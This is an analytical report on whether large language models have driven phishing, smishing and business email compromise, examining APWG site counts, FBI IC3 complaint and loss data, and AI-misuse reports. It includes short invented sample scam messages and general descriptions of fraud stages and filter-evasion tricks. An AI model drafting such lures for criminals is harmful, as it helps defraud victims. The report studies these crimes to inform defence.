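# Phishing and smishing written by large language models: the evidence in APWG and FBI reports

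## What phishing is and who counts it

Phishing is the use of messages or websites that falsely appear to come from someone the victim trusts, in order to steal credentials, data or money. In a typical case, an email that appears to come from a bank leads to a copy of the bank's login page, and the password the victim types there goes to a criminal. The crime is about as old as online banking. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, publishes regular counts in its *Phishing Activity Trends Reports*, whose archive goes back to January 2004.

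Since late 2022 criminals have been able to use large language models (LLMs) for phishing. An LLM is a program trained on a great deal of text that writes fluent text on request. It can write an email that appears to come from a bank, translate it, and rewrite it for each recipient with details from that person's life. Police forces, security companies and the companies that build the models all report that criminals use LLMs this way. It is harder to establish whether more people lose money as a result, because the best-known phishing statistics count websites and complaints, which provide little information about the messages themselves.

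### The terms

Organisations define phishing differently. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) includes both social engineering, which means tricking people, and "technical subterfuge", such as malware that steals passwords directly from a computer. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, includes an older definition that mentions only email and websites. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) defines phishing as unsolicited emails, texts or phone calls, supposedly from a legitimate company, that ask for personal, financial or login details. A fake text about a road toll therefore fits the FBI's definition but not the older one in NIST's glossary.

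Smishing is phishing by SMS or other text message, and vishing is phishing by voice call. However, the FBI used "vishing" for phishing by voice memo in a 2025 warning about criminals who posed as senior US officials.

Other terms describe how much the sender knows about the recipient. In generic phishing the same message goes to many people. An invented example:

> Your parcel is on hold because of an unpaid delivery fee of $1.95. Pay within 24 hours or we will return it to the sender.

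A link follows. The sender knows nothing about the reader and relies on the fact that, among thousands of recipients, some are waiting for a parcel. In spear phishing the criminal writes for one particular recipient and uses facts about that person. Another invented example:

> Hi Dana, glad the Elm Street roof passed inspection. We've changed banks since your last order, so could you send the $18,400 for the slates to the account below? I'm on site until five, so email is easiest. Martin

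This only works if Dana really did buy slates from a Martin, and somebody had to find that out.

Martin's email is also an example of business email compromise (BEC), in which someone poses as an executive, supplier or other trusted party to get an organisation to send money or data. The sender often uses a hacked mailbox, but an FBI guide titled *Business Email Compromise* also lists lookalike addresses that differ from the real one by a letter. BEC often involves no link or fake website, which matters for how it is counted.

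### How a fraud runs

A criminal first needs people to write to. A bulk list of addresses or phone numbers is enough for generic phishing, but spear phishing also requires facts about the targets. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), one of a series of reports on criminal accounts the maker of ChatGPT has found, describes a long-running investment scam that often targeted American men in their forties in the medical professions. The scammers approached them by replying to their social media posts about golf. For BEC, a mailbox is a richer source than social media. The *Business Email Compromise* guide describes malware that gives criminals access to real email threads about billing, and spear-phishing emails that give them access to company accounts and calendars. The details in Martin's note about the slates would come from a thread like that. A model can help with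 the searching and reading in this step, but its ability to write fluently isn't useful yet.

Then someone writes the message, and usually the text of the website behind the link. This is the first step at which a language model directly replaces labour. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a group, probably based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to generate text messages and sent them in bulk to US phone numbers. One of the messages reached an OpenAI investigator.

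The message still has to get past filters, and most tricks for doing so have little to do with writing. Fortra, a security company that contributes data to the APWG, saw a rise in scammers who swapped the contents of the sender-name and subject fields, presumably because filters look for executives' names in the sender-name field. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026), which covers July to September, tracks QR codes, which hide a link inside an image; phishing pages behind a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors; and messages that fake the sender domains of familiar business services. A language model can help indirectly by wording every copy of a message differently, so that a filter that has seen one copy cannot recognise the next by matching the text.

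Most recipients ignore a phishing message, but some click its link. The share who click, called the click rate, is the usual measure in experiments. A click alone usually does not cause a loss. The FBI's *Cyber Criminals Target Victims Using Social Engineering Techniques* (2024) gives the example of an email that seems to come from the victim's phone company and asks for an account update. The criminal collects whatever the victim then enters, such as a password, a birthday, a Social Security number or the answers to security questions. In other frauds, the criminal needs the victim to reply. Fortra noted in the APWG report an increase in what it calls two-step phishing, where the first email is a plausible business inquiry and the phishing link comes only after the victim has answered.

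The fraud needs the most text once a target replies and a conversation begins. The parcel scam skips this step, while a romance or investment scam may involve weeks of conversation. The FBI found that the criminals who impersonated US officials first tried to build rapport, then sent a malicious link under the pretext of moving to another messaging platform. OpenAI describes scammers who pasted what appeared to be their targets' messages into ChatGPT and asked it to continue the conversation as a fake investment expert. In another scheme, people who joined a WhatsApp group saw half a dozen accounts chatting about their investments. The scammers had written the whole exchange and translated it from Chinese in one block.

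The theft comes next, when the victim sends money or the criminal logs in with the stolen password. Scammers do a little writing at this stage too. The Cambodian network in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) told victims to pay activation fees or invented fines, then send screenshots of the transfers as proof.

Last, criminals have to move the money before anyone can stop it. They often rely on money mules, people whose bank accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. According to the APWG, Scripted Sparrow, which Fortra considers the dominant BEC group, controls a large network of mule accounts, most of them at US banks. Money from BEC also travels abroad or into accounts at payment processors and cryptocurrency exchanges. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) names banks in the United Kingdom and Hong Kong as frequent intermediate stops in 2023. It urges victims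 to ask their bank for a recall at once, since the FBI can sometimes help freeze the funds. Better-written messages don't help criminals collect money that a bank has frozen, and a gang short of mule accounts gains little from producing messages faster.

So a language model directly affects the message, the conversation and, to a small degree, the payment instructions. It affects everything else indirectly or not at all.

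### What a language model does

During training, an LLM processes an enormous quantity of text and learns to predict the next word or piece of a word. To write, it predicts one piece, adds it to the text, and predicts again. Further training teaches it to follow requests. This design helps a fraudster in several ways. The output is fluent because the model has learned ordinary usage. It varies because the program normally picks each piece partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same request gives a different email each time. It can be in almost any widely used language because the training text included those languages. It is also easy to personalise, because the model can use details in the request, such as Dana's name, the roof and the price of the slates. A criminal with good English could already write Martin's email by hand in ten minutes, but he could not write fifty thousand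 of them. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT on a free web page that needed no programming. A tailored message that would have taken a capable person minutes to write then cost a fraction of a cent to produce.

The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) says that generative AI saves criminals time and effort, helps them reach a wider audience, and produces translations without the spelling and grammar mistakes that used to give foreign senders away. It is a public warning and does not measure how often any of this happens. OpenAI, which can see what scammers type into its own product, reported in 2025 that most of the activity it disrupted involved adding AI to existing schemes, and that scammers used its product mostly for translation and other simple tasks. Its evidence covers only the accounts it caught.

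### Who counts, and what they count

Two organisations supply most of the figures in news stories about phishing. The first is the APWG, a non-profit industry association founded in 2003, whose roughly 2,200 participating enterprises include banks, online retailers, internet providers and law enforcement bodies. Members and the public forward phishing emails to it, and members also submit the addresses of phishing pages. From these the APWG works out the number of distinct phishing websites, which it publishes every quarter. It counts each site as one "attack", regardless of how many messages led to it, so the 1.07 million attacks it reported for the second quarter of 2026 are websites.

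The second is the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which the FBI set up in May 2000 to take complaints about every kind of online crime. Victims fill in a form on its website. Analysts review complaints as appropriate, assign each a single crime type and an adjusted loss, and pass related cases to police forces. The FBI's yearly totals include investment fraud, extortion and many other crimes as well as phishing. For 2025, they were just over a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses.

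People who quote these numbers often confuse attacks launched, messages received, people deceived and money lost. A hypothetical campaign shows how much these can differ. A gang sets up one fake parcel website and sends 200,000 emails, of which 50,000 get past filters. A thousand people click, a hundred of them enter their card details, and the gang takes an average of $400 from each. Ten victims complain to IC3.

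| Quantity | True value | What the APWG records | What IC3 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks launched | 1 website | 1, if someone reports the site | nothing |
| Messages received | 50,000 | nothing | nothing |
| People deceived | 100 | nothing | 10 complaints |
| Money lost | $40,000 | nothing | $4,000 |

Suppose the gang uses a language model to improve the email, and twice as many people hand over their card details. The APWG's count stays at one, while IC3's figures double, provided that victims are as likely to complain as before. Now suppose the gang keeps the original email but rents a phishing kit (ready-made software that supplies fake websites) and spreads the campaign over fifty sites. The APWG's count rises fifty-fold, though victims lose no more than before. Dana's case adds nothing to the APWG's count of attacks because Martin's email had no website behind it, but it could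 appear in the separate BEC figures that Fortra supplies to the APWG. If Dana's firm files a complaint, IC3 adds $18,400 to its reported losses.

Neither APWG nor IC3 measures how many phishing messages people receive or how many people fall for them. Companies that run email services are better placed to count messages, and Microsoft observed a sharp rise in email-based phishing at the end of the third quarter of 2026. IC3 comes closer to counting the people deceived, but its FBI leaflet invites complaints from any "potential victim", and the same person can file more than once. Experiments that send test messages and record who clicks provide better evidence of how many people fall for phishing.

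Neither the APWG nor the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) investigates who or what wrote a phishing message. The APWG counts sites, targeted brands and distinct email subject lines, which don't show whether a person or a model wrote the message. IC3 introduced a label for artificial intelligence in its 2025 report, but the FBI applies it when a complaint mentions AI. A complaint about an AI-generated video of a celebrity gets the label, while a complaint about a phishing email written entirely by a model does not if the victim noticed nothing odd and never mentioned AI.

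## How the APWG counts phishing attacks and what the counts show

The APWG counts phishing attacks using the emails that members and the public forward to it and the page addresses that members submit, so its count omits pages that nobody reports.

The APWG then removes duplicates. Phishers often give each recipient a different link, so thousands of addresses may lead to one website. The APWG cuts each link down to what it calls its unique base and counts each base once, as one site or "attack". It also publishes two smaller counts, one of the distinct subject lines among the emails it received (labeled "campaigns" in its tables) and one of the brands that phishers imitated, after merging different spellings of the same name.

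Suppose 300 people forward emails from the parcel gang. Each email has a different link, but every link leads to the same site, so the APWG records one attack. The emails have four different subject lines, which it records as four campaigns. It records one brand, even though the parcel company's name was spelled three ways.

Language models can affect these numbers only indirectly. A gang that uses a model to vary its subject lines raises the campaign count without sending more email. Models can also write the code for fake websites, and more sites would raise the headline attack count, though phishing kits already provide such code.

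### The quarterly totals

The table covers six consecutive reports, from the APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2025* (2025) to the one for the second quarter of 2026.

| Quarter | Phishing sites ("attacks") | Email subject lines ("campaigns") |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 1,003,924 | 87,125 |
| Q2 2025 | 1,130,393 (the months add up to 1,050,031) | 80,362 |
| Q3 2025 | 892,494 | 81,710 |
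| Q4 2025 | 853,244 | 45,355 |
| Q1 2026 | 971,181 | 35,583 (the months add up to 50,745) |
| Q2 2026 | 1,069,681 | 83,951 |

Two of the totals disagree with the APWG's own monthly figures. In the *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2025* (2025), the months add up to 80,362 fewer attacks than the total in the text. The difference equals the number of email campaigns that quarter, so somebody probably added the second row of the table to the first. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* (2026) supports this explanation, since it gives 3.8 million attacks for 2025. The year comes to 3,799,693 with the smaller second-quarter number and 3,880,055 with the larger one, which would round to 3.9 million.

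The mistake makes the newest quarter look less unusual than it was. The APWG wrote that its total for the second quarter of 2026 was the highest since the third quarter of 2025, but that quarter's total was lower, at 892,494. The last higher quarter was the second of 2025 according to the published totals, or the fourth of 2023, with 1,077,501 attacks, according to the monthly figures.

The rise in phishing attacks from the first quarter of 2026 to the second came entirely from June. April and May averaged about 322,000 attacks, slightly fewer than the average month of the first quarter, and both were below the same months of 2025. The count then jumped to 425,808 in June, the most since April 2023, when it was 597,789. The APWG gives no reason for the jump. It recorded 2.04 million attacks in the first half of 2026, compared with 2.05 million in the first half of 2025.

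### Did phishing explode after ChatGPT?

A common claim is that phishing exploded after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The APWG's yearly totals are a poor fit for it.

| Year | Attacks (millions) | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.78 | |
| 2020 | 1.85 | +137% |
| 2021 | 2.85 | +54% |
| 2022 | 4.74 | +67% |
| 2023 | 4.99 | +5% |
| 2024 | 3.76 | −25% |
| 2025 | 3.80 | +1% |

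The figures up to 2022 come from an APWG press release, and the one for 2023 from the *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2023* (2024). The rapid growth came before ChatGPT. The count grew sixfold between 2019 and 2022, or about 83 percent a year. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2022* put the growth at more than 150 percent per year, which is too high for the APWG's own totals. Some of the rise may not have been new phishing across the web, since the APWG attributed part of the record count in the third quarter of 2022 to more reports about a few specific brands.

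The best evidence for the claim comes from the first quarter of 2023, when the APWG recorded 1,624,144 attacks, still its quarterly record. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2023* shows the monthly number rising from 495,690 in January to 619,060 in March, when ChatGPT had been public for four months. But the number had also been rising through 2022, and by the third quarter of 2023 the quarterly total had fallen to 999,956, although ChatGPT was still available.

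The APWG attributes part of that fall to Freenom, a company that gave away domain names under country endings such as Tokelau's and Mali's until January 2023. Phishers had used Freenom domains for 14 percent of all attacks worldwide, and they used up their stock by the middle of that year. The loss of this one source of free domains is visible in the APWG's counts, but nobody can separate any effect of free, fluent machine-written text from the growth that was already under way.

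Language models may still have helped phishers. Without them, the fall in 2024 might have been steeper. Better writing could also lower the APWG's count, because a gang whose emails fool more people could earn the same money from fewer sites. But evidence of an explosion in phishing after ChatGPT would have to come from another data series.

The APWG's publicity can also give the wrong impression. In the subheading of its press release on the 2025 figures, the APWG (2026) described phishing, scams and BEC attacks as all rising "markedly" that year. In the text below, it described phishing attacks as "up slightly"; the increase was 1 percent.

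### The missing emails

The campaign count has mostly tracked how many emails reach the APWG, although it should be the most useful of the three counts for finding machine-written text, because a language model makes it easy to vary subject lines.

The monthly count dropped from 32,897 in July 2025 to 18,316 in September. In a December press release, APWG (2025) interpreted this as a real decline in email phishing. The fourth-quarter count was then 45 percent lower than the third-quarter count, and in February 2026 the APWG instead attributed the drop to email systems that blocked users from forwarding phishing emails to it because they treated the messages as harmful. Better filters can therefore lower the count even when phishing has not declined.

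In the *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026), the APWG reported a further fall to 35,583 campaigns, but the monthly figures add up to 50,745. If those figures are right, the count had already begun to recover. It reached 83,951 in the second quarter, with more than half of those campaigns in June, when the number of sites also jumped. There may have been a wave of new campaigns in June, or more reports may have got through, but the APWG's figures aren't enough to tell which.

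The count of sites is more robust. The number of campaigns fell by 45 percent at the end of 2025, but the number of sites fell by only 4 percent, presumably because many site reports come directly from members and don't depend on forwarded mail. Until the end of 2025, the APWG described its count of subject lines as "a rough proxy for the amount of phishing taking place". It rightly dropped the phrase in 2026. October 2022 alone had 101,104 distinct subject lines, more than the whole second quarter of 2026, when members and the public were sending in more emails than before.

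Both counts miss some phishing. Crane Authentication, a company that contributes data to the reports, described fake sites in early 2026 that appear only to visitors who arrive by a particular route, such as a Bing search for a bank's login page. Everyone else sees harmless content, so an investigator who opens the address directly may find nothing to report. Criminals also use ads, which leave victims with no email to forward. ZeroFox, another contributor, found that malicious activity in ads on Meta's platforms rose by 571 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026, but it published only growth rates, so the starting point may have been tiny.

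### Fortra's data on business email compromise

The APWG relies on Fortra for data on business email compromise (BEC), which Fortra compiles by examining thousands of attempts each quarter. Fortra reported 88 percent more attempts to obtain a wire transfer in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first. The average amount requested rose 45 percent, to $61,732.

Much of the increase came from Scripted Sparrow, the gang with the large network of mule accounts. Fortra first noticed it in June 2024 and places its members mainly in Nigeria, South Africa and Türkiye. The gang sends accounts departments an invoice for executive coaching, along with a completed US tax form. The email includes a forged exchange below the message between the coaching firm and an executive at the target company, to make the expense look already approved. Fortra estimates that the gang sends up to 6 million emails a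 month.

A gang that large moves the averages. Scripted Sparrow usually asks for a little under $50,000, and the average request stayed between $42,000 and $51,000 for the three quarters before the latest one. Before that, it varied much more, from $128,980 at the end of 2024 to $42,236 and then $83,099. These figures are amounts requested, whereas the FBI's $3 billion for BEC in 2025 is what victims reported losing.

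Fortra publishes only the quarterly change in wire-transfer attempts, not their number. Compounded, these changes imply about five times as many attempts in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, while the count of phishing websites stayed flat. But wire transfers are a minority of business email compromise (BEC) scams. They made up 17 percent of the scams Fortra saw in the latest quarter, down from 19 percent the quarter before, while gift cards made up 54 percent. If wire-transfer attempts rose by 88 percent while their share fell, other kinds of BEC must have roughly doubled, which is hard to attribute to Scripted Sparrow.

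### What the reports contain about AI

In the six reports covering January 2025 to June 2026, neither the APWG nor its contributors discuss AI-written text. The only mention of AI is in the company description of Mimecast, a contributor that advertises an "AI-powered" security platform.

The nearest thing to a finding about language models is a remark on Scripted Sparrow in the *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2025* (2025). According to the report, the volume of the group's attacks "suggests the use of automation" to produce a unique invoice and message for every target. A language model could do this, but so could a mail-merge program, which inserts names into a template. A coaching invoice needs little more than the right names in the right places, so six million targeted emails a month would have been possible this way in 2015.

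The number of brands that phishers imitate might also reflect the use of language models. The APWG recorded 427 brands in the third quarter of 2025 and 941 in the second quarter of 2026. Phishers attacked half of the 941 five times or fewer, and the APWG notes that they keep making page templates for lesser-known and regional companies. Language models would make the text and code for such templates easier to produce. But phishers imitated 599 brands in October 2022, before ChatGPT was available, and 552 in June 2026, so the recent growth mostly returns the number to its earlier level.

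APWG totals are not evidence for or against the claim that AI is driving phishing, because the APWG doesn't check who or what wrote an email.

### Other organisations' counts

Microsoft counts messages, and for much of 2026 its counts moved in the opposite direction from the APWG's. It detected about 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter (Mitchell, 2026, *Microsoft reports 8.3bn phishing threats as QR codes surge*) and reported 7.6 billion for the second. In June, the APWG's busiest month in three years, Microsoft detected 2.4 billion, down from 2.7 billion in April. Its third-quarter total was 7.3 billion, but nearly 3 billion of those came in September, 41 percent more than in August.

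In the second quarter of 2026, reported phishing websites rose but phishing emails to Microsoft's customers did not. The two organisations need not be contradicting each other, because the number of sites and emails can move separately. Their findings on BEC overlap a little more. *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026* (2026), published by KnowBe4, which sells security training, quotes Microsoft as seeing a brief surge in April and then a return to roughly normal levels. That surge could be part of the increase Fortra measured.

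Interisle, a consulting group that collects reports of phishing addresses from several feeds, counts attacks in the way closest to the APWG's. Its data, published on the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* pages, show that attacks more than doubled, from 1,963,390 in the year to April 2025 to 4,251,720 in the year to April 2026. But the APWG's total, counted from April to March, fell slightly over nearly the same two years, from 3.80 million to 3.77 million.

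Two counts of the same kind of thing shouldn't diverge like this, and it is hard to say which is closer to the truth. The number of reports Interisle collected also nearly doubled, from 3.9 million to 7.3 million, which could reflect more phishing or better feeds. The two projects aren't wholly separate, since Greg Aaron, who edits the APWG's reports, co-wrote one of Interisle's annual studies. Both show attacks rising in the middle of 2026. The Cybercrime Information Center counted 1,028,332 attacks from February to April and 1,450,117 from May to July, a 41 percent rise, which makes it more likely that the APWG's June jump was real.

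The security company Proofpoint reports the steepest growth, at least in Europe. *Phishing Rises Three Times Faster in Europe Than Globally* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Proofpoint's phishing detections rose 4.5 times in Europe, sixfold in the United Kingdom and 1.5 times worldwide from July 2025 to September 2026. Proofpoint counts detections among its own customers, so the figures also depend on who those customers are and what its software recognises.

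Attacks grew more in the United Kingdom than in neighbouring countries, the opposite of what we would expect if language models had driven the rise in Europe by giving criminals fluent German or Polish for free. But Daniel Blackford, Proofpoint's vice president of threat research, told reporters in November 2026 that attackers had widely adopted coding assistants and other AI tools over the previous six to eight months. He said that a year earlier he would have called the subject a bit overhyped. His judgement deserves some weight because he watches attackers for a living, but Proofpoint's growth figures don't separate attacks that used AI from attacks that did not.

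As of early December 2026, the APWG had not released its third-quarter report; it released the previous year's on December 10. The new report should show whether June was the start of a climb or an isolated month, and whether the September surge in Microsoft's email data also appears in the APWG's count of websites.

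## How the FBI counts cybercrime losses and what it attributes to AI

The FBI's figures come from complaints by people who believe a crime has happened, and many of the figures are in dollars, so they measure harm better than the APWG's count of websites. But several people make decisions about a complaint before it becomes part of a published total, and those decisions determine how much of the loss appears under "phishing".

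### What happens to a complaint

Suppose Dana sent the $18,400 to the scammer posing as Martin and then went to IC3's website to report it. The FBI's leaflet advises victims to keep the emails and payment records and to write down what they know about the criminal, such as bank accounts and phone numbers. In her report, Dana describes what happened and how much she lost, but she can leave out her age.

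According to the FBI's 2025 report, analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and can adjust the loss a victim entered. IC3 converts foreign currencies into dollars where it can and tries not to count the same loss twice when a victim files more than once. The only other adjustment the FBI describes is for ransomware, where the figure normally excludes lost business, wages and the cost of outside specialists. A company that refuses to pay a ransom and spends a million dollars rebuilding its systems could therefore appear in the statistics with a loss of zero.

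Each complaint gets one crime type from a list of 26. It can also get one or more descriptors, which label the medium or tool the criminal used. The descriptors in 2025 were cryptocurrency, crimes against children and, for the first time, AI. The FBI treats all of this as provisional because an investigation can change the crime type or the loss after the report is published.

The FBI would most likely count Dana's complaint under BEC and not in its phishing figures, although Martin's email was also spear phishing. The FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report* describes a similar real case, in which home buyers in the Denver area wired $956,342 to a criminal's account after receiving an email that seemed to come from their real estate agents. The FBI calls the email "spoofed" and the crime BEC, although it has a phishing/spoofing crime type.

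Phishing/spoofing was the most frequent complaint of 2025, with 191,561 cases, or 19 percent of the total. Reported losses were $215.8 million, about 1 percent of the $20.877 billion that victims reported for all crimes. The average loss per phishing complaint was $1,127, compared with $123,005 for BEC. These figures are a poor measure of what phishing costs victims, because when a phishing message leads to a large theft, the FBI often classifies it as a different crime.

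In account takeover fraud, criminals get into a victim's account, for example by posing as the bank's support staff. The FBI counted about 4,700 such complaints in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million, but it has no crime type called account takeover. Even if all the losses in the phishing category came from account takeovers, at least $144 million in takeover losses must be recorded in other categories, perhaps personal data breach, which had losses of $1.3 billion.

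Phishing is also missing from the FBI's best-known subtotal. The FBI attributes $17.7 billion, or 85 percent of all losses, to "cyber-enabled fraud", which it says covers 452,868 complaints. The complaint counts for individual crime types add up to exactly that number without phishing/spoofing, personal data breaches, harassment, threats, "other" and the five types involving attacks on computer systems or phone accounts. In 2024 the FBI counted phishing among "cyber threats", but the 2025 report includes it in neither group. News coverage makes this easy to miss. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), for instance, gives the fraud total and then names phishing as the most frequent complaint, so a reader could reasonably assume that the total includes phishing.

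### Fewer phishing complaints, larger losses

The table gives the three crime types most relevant to this subject. It starts in 2022 because ChatGPT came out at the end of that year.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing/spoofing, complaints | 321,136 | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |
| Phishing/spoofing, losses | $160.0m | $18.7m | $70.0m | $215.8m |
| BEC, complaints | 21,832 | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 |
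| BEC, losses | $2.74bn | $2.95bn | $2.77bn | $3.05bn |
| Investment fraud, complaints | 30,529 | 39,570 | 47,919 | 72,984 |
| Investment fraud, losses | $3.31bn | $4.57bn | $6.57bn | $8.65bn |

Between 2023 and 2025, phishing complaints fell by more than a third while losses rose more than elevenfold. The FBI's figures are compatible with criminals using language models to send fewer, better messages and take more from each victim, but they are also compatible with several more ordinary explanations.

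The fall in complaints may be largely due to a drop in reports from the United Kingdom. The FBI's *2023 Internet Crime Report* lists 288,355 complaints from there, a third of the worldwide total. The number fell to 102,692 in 2024 and 4,106 in 2025. This looks more like a bulk transfer of reports that later stopped than a change in how many individual Britons chose to complain. The FBI does not break the British complaints down by crime type. If many of them were about phishing, their disappearance could account for the whole fall, and phishing complaints from everywhere else must have risen.

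Total complaints to IC3 rose by 15 percent between 2023 and 2025, from 880,418 to 1,008,597. Excluding the United Kingdom, they rose by 70 percent, from about 592,000 to just over a million.

The rise in phishing losses depends heavily on the starting year. Losses fell by almost 90 percent between 2022 and 2023, and the average per complaint fell from $498 to $63. It seems unlikely that phishing became that much less lucrative in a single year, especially the year criminals got free access to language models. Analysts may have started filing the expensive cases under other crime types, or 2022 may have included a few very large losses. Measured from 2022, phishing losses rose by 35 percent, while IC3's losses for all crimes doubled.

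Phishing complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency made up $111 million, or 51 percent, of the 2025 losses, though there were only 7,164 of them, less than 4 percent of the year's phishing complaints. The other 184,000 had an average loss of $568. Thieves emptying crypto wallets could explain the difference, since a wallet can hold a lot of money and no bank can refund it. The FBI's 2024 report can't be used to check whether this was new in 2025, because somebody seems to have pasted in the wrong column in place of the crypto losses. The figure given for phishing, $28,546,213, matches to the dollar the losses of people over 60 to data breaches in another table, and the next eleven figures also match that table, in the same order.

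The average loss per complaint can also change when scammers send different kinds of messages, even if the messages are just as convincing as before. In 2024, the FBI received 59,271 complaints about road-toll scams, with total losses of $129,624, or about two dollars per complaint.

### Are older people falling for more phishing?

People over 60 filed 2,856 phishing complaints in 2023, 23,252 in 2024 and 48,064 in 2025. Their phishing losses rose from $3.4 million to $77.0 million. These figures alone don't show whether AI caused the apparent seventeenfold increase in complaints over two years.

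But most of the later rise probably comes from more complete records of age. People in their fifties filed 2,060 phishing complaints in 2024 and 26,782 in 2025, a thirteenfold increase, and other age groups show similar jumps, yet the total number of phishing complaints barely changed. About one in six phishing complaints included an age in 2024, compared with about four in five in 2025. For complaints of all kinds, the share with an age rose from 48 percent in 2023 to 63 percent in 2024 and 78 percent in 2025. The loss of the British complaints may be part of the reason, if those came without ages.

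Among phishing complainants whose age the FBI knew, the share over 60 fell from more than two thirds in 2024 to less than one third in 2025. I would not read that as good news for older people, because something odd evidently happened with the 2024 age records. They show people over 60 filing eleven times as many complaints as people in their fifties. The safest conclusion is that the numbers for people over 60 can't be compared from year to year.

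### Losses before and after ChatGPT

Total reported losses for all crimes are less sensitive to these problems, since they don't depend on ages or crime types. Losses were $4.2 billion in 2020, $10.3 billion in 2022 and $20.9 billion in 2025. They grew by about 57 percent a year in the two years before ChatGPT and about 27 percent a year in the three years after. The dollar increases were closer, at about $3 billion a year before and $3.5 billion a year after. As with the APWG's count of websites, the fastest percentage growth came in the earlier years.

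BEC is the most interesting of the three crime types in the table because it relies mainly on fluent, well-informed business emails, which language models make easy to write. BEC losses rose by 11 percent between 2022 and 2025, and complaints by 13 percent, while losses to investment fraud rose by 161 percent. If models had made BEC emails much more successful, BEC losses should have grown quickly, so the slow growth is some evidence that writing was never what limited BEC. A gang also needs access to a mailbox and a bank account to receive the money, and a model supplies neither. The FBI's totals measure only the net effect, so it is also possible that criminals got better at deception while companies and banks got better at checking payments at the same rate.

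Investment fraud takes weeks of conversation, so it needs much more text than BEC, and its losses grew much faster. That fits the idea that criminals gain more when conversations become easy to write than when messages do. However, investment fraud losses had also more than doubled between 2021 and 2022, from $1.46 billion to $3.31 billion, when criminals had to write the conversations themselves.

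### The AI label

IC3 received 22,364 complaints with the AI-related descriptor in 2025, with losses of $893.3 million. These made up 2.2 percent of all complaints and 4.3 percent of all losses. The table lists the main crime types and the share of each that has the descriptor.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | Share of that type | AI-related losses | Share of that type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
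| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0m | 7.3% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6m | 3.5% |
| Confidence/romance fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0m | 2.0% |
| Phishing/spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3m | 4.8% |
| BEC | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3m | 1.0% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3m | 4.3% |

Investment fraud makes up 71 percent of the $893 million in AI-related losses, and phishing about 1 percent. People over 60 reported $352 million of the total.

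A complaint gets the AI label if it mentions AI, even if the mention isn't about the criminal's methods and nobody has shown that the criminal used AI. If a man loses $80,000 on a fake trading site that promised an "AI trading bot", the $80,000 goes into the total even if the criminals invented the bot and wrote the site and messages by hand. So does the loss of a woman who guesses, from the lack of spelling mistakes, that ChatGPT wrote the email that fooled her, whether or not she is right.

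The FBI doesn't publish the complaints, so there is no way to know how many mention AI but don't involve AI fraud. Some may be in the copyright and counterfeit category, which has the highest AI share of losses of any crime type, at 38 percent, or $10.1 million from only 63 complaints. A complaint that someone trained a model on an author's work would refer to AI and might claim a very large loss, but it would have nothing to do with fraud by AI.

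The label also excludes victims who didn't notice the AI, and they are probably more common where a model wrote the text than where it cloned a voice or made a video. The shares in the table fit this, as they are lowest for phishing and BEC, where the victim may see only one short message, and higher for investment, employment and romance fraud, where the victim may see videos or talk to the criminal for weeks. The label may thus depend more on how visible AI is than on how much criminals use it. If Proofpoint's Daniel Blackford is right that attackers have widely adopted AI tools, 0.4 percent is far too low an estimate of the share of phishing that involves them.

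The label also doesn't separate text from other uses of AI. The FBI's examples for BEC include chat programs that write emails in the style of a chief executive and cloned voices that ask for a payment. For employment fraud, it describes applicants who seem to use fake voices in online interviews, with lip movements that don't match the sound. Investment scams involve generated conversations and videos of trusted figures. For romance fraud, the FBI gives one separate figure, more than $5 million lost to "distress" scams, where the caller pretends to be a relative in trouble and may imitate that person's voice. It gives no comparable figure for messages written by a language model, so any figure for LLM-written phishing based on this table is a guess.

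The $10.3 million is the sum of the losses in 803 complaints that mentioned AI in some way and that an IC3 analyst had filed under phishing. It includes phishing by phone call, because the FBI's definition of phishing does. It leaves out every email that a model wrote but the victim thought a person had written, and every phishing email that led to a large transfer and was filed under business email compromise (BEC). The true losses from phishing that involved language models could be many times higher, or in principle lower if most of the 803 people only suspected AI. At least one academic paper on machine-written phishing nevertheless gives the $10.3 million as the total for those losses.

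The FBI's definitions require only a reference to AI for a complaint to get the AI label, but its pages on particular frauds describe the same complaints as "BEC scams involving AI" and romance scams "with a likely AI-nexus". This wording encourages readers to treat the label as evidence that AI was used. The FBI also compares the $632 million in AI-related investment losses with the more than $8 billion in investment losses overall, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the comparison doesn't show it, because the gap would look the same if most investment scams involved no AI.

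SecureWorld's article *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* calls the figure "a floor, not a ceiling". This is probably right for the use of AI in crime as a whole, because missed cases are likely to outnumber mistaken ones, but that is a judgement about how criminals work. The figure would be a certain minimum only if all 22,364 complaints actually involved AI, and the label doesn't guarantee that.

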